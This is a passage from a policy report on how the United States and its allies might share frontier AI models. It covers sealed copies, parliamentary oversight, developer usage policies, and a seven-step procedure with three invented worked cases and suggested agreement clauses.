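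These controls fail once anyone holds readable weights, because they can run the model on machines that don't require a signature. A thief could do this, as could a host government that had broken the seal. The developer can do it from the start because it made the weights. A shared key therefore controls only the allies' sealed copies, unless the developer also agrees to run the American original inside sealed machines. An ally might fairly ask for that, but the developer is unlikely to accept because it has to study and retrain its model every day.

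### Who can examine an ally's use

AISI's July incident became known because the institute reported it. AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Järviniemi and colleagues state, so a minister answers to Parliament for it and a committee can question its staff. An intelligence agency that had the same accident would answer mainly to the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, which takes most of its evidence in private. Ministers may also withhold some material from that committee.

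Britain also has a commissioner who inspects the use of surveillance powers and a tribunal that hears complaints about them. Their authority depends on which legal power an agency is using, not on its software, so they could examine a model that sorts intercepted messages but perhaps not one that drafts military plans. A court also can't act until somebody knows or suspects enough to bring a case.

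The European Parliament can question the head of the EU's cybersecurity agency about the agency's work with Mythos 5. The AI Act exempts purely military use, so oversight of a defence ministry's copy would depend on that country's parliament, auditors and courts, whose access to secrets varies widely.

Two governments could share a model that neither country's overseers can fully examine. Congress can question the Commerce Department and the developer and attach conditions to later transfers, but it cannot summon a German minister. American inspectors would have only the rights the ally granted them in the agreement. The ally's own inspectors may need American consent to examine the model, unless the agreement exempts them from the third-party rule.

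The arrangements after the July incident show how records can be inspected without opening them to everyone. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. They also gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access for an independent review. Governments could use the same structure for classified logs, with cleared inspectors in place of METR, but only if the ally kept the logs long enough. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and a ministry that deleted its records after 90 days would no longer have had the relevant logs.

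A developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model, binds a foreign ministry if the ministry accepts it in a contract. Google Cloud includes its policy in the terms for its air-gapped service and gives governments no more rights than ordinary commercial customers, unless they negotiate otherwise. A customer that turns off or changes the safety filters is solely responsible for what the model then produces. Google may suspend a generative service immediately if it suspects certain violations, such as distillation. A ministry that needs the service in an emergency should negotiate for a warning and a chance to reply before any suspension.

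A developer that hosts the model can enforce its policy by ending the service, but if a government holds a full copy, the developer would first have to learn of the violation and then sue. American and British courts generally allow claims against a foreign state over a commercial contract, but they rarely let the winner seize military property, and much of the evidence would be secret. Threatening to withhold the next version would usually be more effective than threatening to sue.

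A usage policy also cannot overrule the ally's law. If a statute requires an agency to carry out surveillance that the developer forbids, the agency will probably obey the statute and breach the contract. Governments may also retaliate against the developer. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses, the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk", according to RUSI. An allied ministry has less power over an American company, but it can exclude the developer from its own contracts. Any limit that both governments consider essential should therefore be in the agreement between them, so that the developer does not have to enforce it alone.

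## Choosing an arrangement, with three worked cases

Before two governments write such limits into an agreement, they have to decide what kind of access it will cover. Negotiations can easily happen in the wrong order, with the ally asking for weights and the supplier refusing before either has said what the model is for.

### A procedure in seven steps

1. Name the purpose. The ally writes down the task, who will do it, how new the model has to be and what would happen if it stopped for a week. "Sovereign AI" is not a purpose, because nobody can test whether an arrangement has delivered it. A ministry that starts from this slogan may pay for a secure data centre and then find that most of its staff wanted help with drafting letters.
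2. Choose the least access that serves the purpose. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, separates three dangers for a country that imports AI: the supplier may raise prices, divert scarce computing capacity to other customers, or cut the country off. The ability to switch suppliers deals with the first danger, and buying from several sources of computing helps with the second. Only the third calls for secure machines at home. An ally that demands weights because it fears price rises will have to guard them for years, when a second contract would have solved its problem.
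3. Check the law on both sides before buying equipment. Otherwise a ministry might install its servers and only then learn that its maintenance contractor employs engineers from a third country, who may need American permission to work on them.
4. Estimate the added risk of theft, using the formula for several custodians with a high and a low guess for each site. A common mistake would be to count governments instead of copies. If a ministry keeps the weights at a main site, a backup site and a test laboratory, each with a 3 per cent yearly risk, its chance of losing them is 8.7 per cent.
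5. Set controls against the likeliest failures. A supplier that buys the best tamper-resistant chips and leaves one guard on the night shift has spent its money badly. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that much of the near-term cyber risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models. The controls should therefore also limit what the model itself can reach.
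6. Assign authority to stop the model. Each site needs an official and a deputy who may switch it off without asking anyone. If the governments have promised only to consult each other, a duty officer may spend the night trying to reach a minister while an agent keeps running.
7. Agree on review and exit, including what the ally will use afterwards. Australia has committed its A$2 billion Top Secret cloud to Amazon and has no other platform in place at that classification, as Merchant (2026), in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, points out. If the terms with Amazon worsen, Australian agencies will have no ready alternative.

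If the risk in step 4 is too high, the two sides can go back to step 2 and consider an arrangement between the four main forms. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests limits such as sharing a model one to three generations old or one built for a single field, or capping the number of copies the ally can run at once.

The ally should also try an open-weight model on the task before it asks for a closed one, because whether an open model is good enough depends heavily on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American tests in which Kimi K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 also did not produce the most serious kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. These results are a good reason for a team that hunts for the hardest software flaws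 to want a closed model, but not for an office that summarises documents.

### Keeping all the weights at home

The supplier's simplest policy is to keep all weights in the United States. The best argument for it is that a mistake would be permanent. Tech Policy Press observes that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated", so a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. Every foreign site also adds a chance of theft, and the American government has less power to investigate there. Yusuf Mahmood, a RAND researcher, told Transformer to expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure if companies build abroad. Allies can get most of what they want through hosted access from American data centres.

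Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, think the worry that an electricity shortage will force American companies abroad is overblown, because much of the problem is slow permitting, which American regulators can fix. They would still let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf, though not their largest and most sophisticated operations, and they name Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable places to find energy.

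Keeping weights at home makes most sense for a new model with strong hacking abilities while no one else has a comparable one, and much less sense once anyone can download one. An ally that must work offline can't use a model supplied this way and may turn to Chinese weights instead. A supplier could reasonably make this policy the default and require each ally to justify an exception.

### Data centres in exchange for access

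Leicht's *Cut Off* proposes that allies offer American cloud companies cheap energy and other favourable terms for building data centres, in return for contracts guaranteeing access to frontier models. If a company broke its promise, the ally could cut the power and leave it with an expensive, idle building. If Washington ordered the cut-off, it would anger American companies with money at stake.

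That penalty grows with the length of the cut-off. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that, for another project, 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres would cost $275–300 billion, or roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a 100-megawatt site costs about $5 billion. If it loses its value evenly over five years, each idle day costs the owner about $2.7 million. A suspension as long as the one in June 2026 would cost about $49 million, which a large cloud company could easily absorb. A year would cost $1 billion, enough to make the company lobby hard. The trade therefore protects an ally much better against a long cut-off than a short one.

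An unpowered data centre is also useless to the ally. A better remedy would be the right to rent the chips at cost during a cut-off and run an open-weight model on them. The ally would have to check that the chips' export licences allow this.

Merchant proposes a broader version for Australia, with separate agreements with the US government, the AI developers and the cloud companies. Australia would offer land and power for training American models, processed minerals such as gallium, and national security testing. Merchant thinks Australia should make itself so useful that cutting it off would hurt the United States. In Merchant's view, a close ally cannot credibly threaten to withhold such contributions, because their value comes from the alliance. Both sides could still agree on a penalty in advance, since nobody would then have to make a threat during a dispute.

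Both plans rely on Washington to weigh the costs before it acts. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June suspension began, Leicht doubts that economic incentives bind the current administration but still considers such deals the best option. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo based on a workshop held that month, adds that many countries have little that the United States wants, and that those that do may be able to use their leverage only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere.

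### Building models together

The United States could also share the machines that train models. AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, includes joint work on AI and quantum technology. Much of the computing power this work needs is in the US Department of Energy's laboratories, which a November 2025 executive order linked in a programme called the Genesis Mission. In December, the department announced collaboration agreements with 24 organisations (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). All 24 are American, according to *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (Sofi, 2026).

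Sofi would let the AUKUS allies use the research agreements that are open to American companies. Officials would approve agreed defence priorities in advance and review exploratory research case by case, and Congress would receive notice of large allocations. The agreements would include monitoring of how allies use the machines, a ban on transfers to third parties, and termination clauses. An ally would own any model trained on its own defence data, such as Australian sonar recordings.

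This proposal is stronger than the Foundation for American Innovation's, which would let Five Eyes partners use shared computing only after American deployment and would tie that access to a commitment to manufacture mainly in the United States. Sofi's plan sends no frontier weights abroad, so it adds little risk of theft. But it gives allies only computing time, so a government that wants to use Claude or GPT would still need a separate agreement. It also reverses the problem of the sealed copy, because the ally's secret data would sit in a building that the United States controls. Sofi wants technical safeguards against American access, but a host government with enough time could probably defeat them. Staffing would be slow because Australia and the United States don't recognise each other's security clearances and would have to vet every researcher twice.

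Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes further, proposing that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. The data centres would be in the United States, under American security. Allies would share the cost and contribute talent, energy and chip-making equipment. The US government would probably make the main decisions, but allies could object or leave.

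Belfield describes two ways to share the finished model. The project could host it centrally for users in every member country to query, or send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would fine-tune the model and offer it locally. Belfield compares the second method to a central plant that supplies enriched uranium to power stations, subject to inspection. Inspectors would check that no licence holder had copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into them. They could not detect copying by looking for missing material, as they can with uranium, because the original weights would still be in place.

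The case for the joint project assumes that computing power will remain the main source of progress, making training too expensive for almost any single company. Belfield accepts that major improvements in algorithms would weaken this case. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train suggests that this has partly happened. Belfield also ranks the joint project as less feasible than a private or national one. The two methods of sharing are still useful, because a private developer could adopt either without a joint project.

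A group of mid-sized countries could instead train its own models without the United States. Hatz, Wan and Andersson Lipcsey argue for this from Sweden's position in *Access is Not Safety*. Members would be sure of access to their own models and could influence how they are trained, which no access agreement offers. A few countries would start by pooling chips, energy, researchers and data, using methods that let data centres in different countries work on one training run.

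Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that Europe has only about a tenth of America's working AI computing capacity, and that nobody has shown the newest of these methods working at the scale of the largest models. Leicht roughly estimates that a serious attempt would cost $500 billion over four years, including about 3 million advanced chips. The most likely members would be the EU, Canada and Australia, and Washington could tempt any of them away with data-centre investment or an exemption from export controls. The chips would also be largely American designs, so the project would depend on American export licences from the start.

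Even if such a developer succeeded, it could not help an ally that needs a model next year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures that most governments could start now: negotiated access, control over the machines that run models, open-weight models as a fallback, shared regional projects and better basic security. They think only a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace.

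### Assumptions for the three cases

The cases below are invented. They assume a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing the weights when only the developer holds them. The other risks are guesses for illustration.

| Case | Form chosen | Assumed yearly risk at the new site | Added yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close ally's testing institute | Hosted access with extra privileges | No new site | Close to zero |
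| NATO defence ministry | Sealed copy | 3% | 2.9 percentage points |
| Gulf data centre | Hosted access on the partner's soil | 10% | 9.8 percentage points |

### A testing institute that wants a model before release

A close ally's institute has 15 testers and wants six weeks with a model before its release. They need versions with and without safety filters, and they want to study the model's internal states. None of their test questions is secret, and the US Commerce Department has approved the institute.

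Hosted access is enough if the developer keeps the version fixed for six weeks and runs the institute's probes on its own machines. A sealed copy in the institute's building would give the testers more privacy. If the yearly risk of theft is 5 per cent, lending the copy for six weeks would add about 0.6 percentage points to the chance of theft, and four such loans a year would add about 2.3. That added risk might be acceptable, but these tests don't require a sealed copy.

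The main danger is that someone takes over a tester's account and uses the unfiltered version for hacking. The developer should restrict each account to a named person and machine, and cap the number of queries. The institute should keep agents off the internet unless a test requires it, as AISI now does.

The institute also needs a firm start date. The White House reversal that The Straits Times reported in October lets developers give Britain early access but doesn't require them to. The institute should ask the developer to promise access at least six weeks before release, and to say whether it will delay the release if the American review runs late.

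Merchant wants Australia's AI safety institute to specialise in national security tests based on intelligence about what adversaries can do. A developer that hosted those tests could infer some of that intelligence from the questions. If the questions became secret, the institute should instead borrow a sealed copy that exposes the model's internal states. The institute has only A$7.5 million a year, against about A$132 million for Britain's, so it would probably do better to put the machine holding the copy in an intelligence agency's building than to pay for its own guards.

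### A defence ministry with no outside connection

A NATO defence ministry wants 3,000 staff to use a frontier model to search secret files and draft plans on an isolated network. It has a security agreement with the United States, one well-guarded site and its own cleared engineers. It must be able to work for 60 days without a delivery. It does not plan to use the model for offensive hacking or to retrain it extensively.

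A sealed copy fits this case because hosted access is impossible and a full copy would give the ministry more than it needs. Each permission would last 90 days and a courier would bring a new one every 30, so the ministry would always have at least 60 days left. The best precedent, OpenAI's o3 on the classified network at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is American. The first delivery to an ally would probably take longer than either side expects.

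The supplier should deliver each model three months after its public release. Claude Fable 5 led the open-weight models for about five months, so a thief who stole a similar model after a three-month delay would gain a lead of two months at most. The thief would also have less time to steal the model while it was still ahead. If the yearly risk of theft is 3 per cent, the delay cuts the expected loss for each model from about a day of lead to less than four hours. The ministry would lose little by waiting, since it has to test each version before staff rely on it.

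The same delay weakens the ministry's case for a sealed copy, because the best open-weight model would be only about two months behind it. That model is Chinese, and many defence ministries would refuse to run it on a secret network. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026, so the sealed copy would be about three months ahead of it. If staff compare the models' answers to 200 real tasks in a blind trial and see no useful difference, the ministry should take the open-weight model and avoid the cost of the seal.

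Either way, the ministry should own the software around the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that the state control the programs that route requests, keep logs and authorise actions, and treat suppliers' models as replaceable. The ministry could then switch to a second model when the first stops, and it should practise the switch for a day every few months. With a tested fallback, it could also accept a shorter permission, which would make a safety stop more effective.

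A backup site would almost double the added risk if it held a running copy. The ministry can avoid most of that increase by storing only encrypted weights there and bringing in the key when the main site fails.

### A Gulf partner that hosts a data centre

An American cloud company wants to own and staff a large data centre in a Gulf state that has no defence treaty with the United States. The state offers cheap power and wants guaranteed access to frontier models in return. The site would serve businesses and ministries across the region.

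The assumed risk is high because the host government could act against the site. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that physical access would make it easier for a Gulf host to steal weights, and that the host might seize a data centre if it expected a major breakthrough. It noted that Saudi agents had infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stolen sensitive information. On the assumed figures, the site would raise the total yearly chance of theft from 2 to 11.8 per cent.

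The company can still run models there, but only those already on public sale. Its own staff should be the only administrators, and the keys should stay outside the country. It should not train frontier models or keep restricted cyber models at the site. This matches the Institute for Progress's preference for American-operated cloud services in countries that are not close allies. Brookings argues that governments should decide which kinds of computing can go to which countries, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign sites altogether.

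The company could reduce the risk further by serving each new model from the United States for its first three months. Sending data through 14,000 kilometres of cable and back would add about a seventh of a second, which few users would notice in an answer that takes several seconds to write. As with the defence ministry's copy, the three-month delay in sending the weights abroad would cut the expected loss of lead by more than four-fifths.

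The host should get a guaranteed share of the site's computing capacity, but no promise that the newest model will run there. The United States can ask for commitments in return. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want Gulf governments to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, pass their own export controls, keep American and Chinese technology apart, and let American officials verify how and where people use the systems. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* also calls for clear conditions, citing the risks of diversion to China, theft and misuse. Because drones could destroy the site, the company should be ready to serve its customers from another region.

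The choice depends most on who administers the machines. If the host insisted on giving its own engineers administrator rights, the company should keep the weights out and serve the region from elsewhere.

### Clauses for the agreement

The periods in this table are suggestions, and the two sides should adjust them to the purpose.

| Clause | Terms to settle |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Allowed and forbidden tasks, with the same list in the developer's contract; who decides unclear cases |
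| Onward sharing | No transfer of weights, retrained versions or distilled models without consent; advance permission to report a flaw to whoever can repair it |
| Retraining | Which changes the ally may make, which safety tests must follow, and who owns the result |
| Logs | What the ally records, who may read it, and storage for at least a year |
| Incident notice | A definition of an incident, a first report within 24 hours and a full one within 30 days, with the same duty on the supplier |
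| Inspection | Short-notice visits to the ally's site; the ally's right to audit the software and have its own overseers examine the model |
| Updates | Delivery within a fixed number of days after release, and safety repairs at once |
| Notice before withdrawal | None for a safety stop, but evidence within three days; six months for a political cut-off |
| Destruction of copies | Witnessed deletion, destruction of keys and storage, and a continuing duty to guard any copy that turns up |

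Merchant would add the same capabilities and release dates as American users get, availability on classified systems, and no unreasonable limits on use. For hosted services, the ally also needs terms on price and capacity. A general memorandum with a developer is unlikely to cover all this. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but Merchant finds they only partly address secure government use.

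Both the developer and the US government have to sign the clause on withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski note that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access in June. The agreement should also be kept separate from other disputes. According to Merchant, the United States made its technology deal with Britain conditional on progress in unrelated trade talks, which let it suspend the deal as a punishment. Merchant wants Australia's version to exempt the country from export controls on frontier models. AUKUS provides a precedent, since Washington certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed defence trade without licences.

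A promise of notice is more credible if breaking it costs money. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests setting penalties in advance and placing valuable resources in escrow, where a third party holds them until both sides have met their obligations. The supplier could deposit enough money to run the ally's services on another model for six months, and the ally would receive it if the supplier cut off access for political reasons without notice. The two sides could also proceed in stages, starting with hosted access and moving to a sealed copy after a year without a serious breach. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that such measures may fail if one country's AI becomes so powerful that the country can break its promises with little consequence.

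The destruction clause achieves more with a sealed copy than with a full one. With a sealed copy, inspectors can watch the ally destroy the keys and the chips that held them. If the seal has held, any encrypted files left behind are useless. With a full copy, inspectors have to trust that the ally has kept no backup, retrained version or distilled model. Merchant calls transferred weights a depreciating asset. A hidden copy is therefore most valuable in the first months after the agreement ends, so the supplier should use its inspection rights then.
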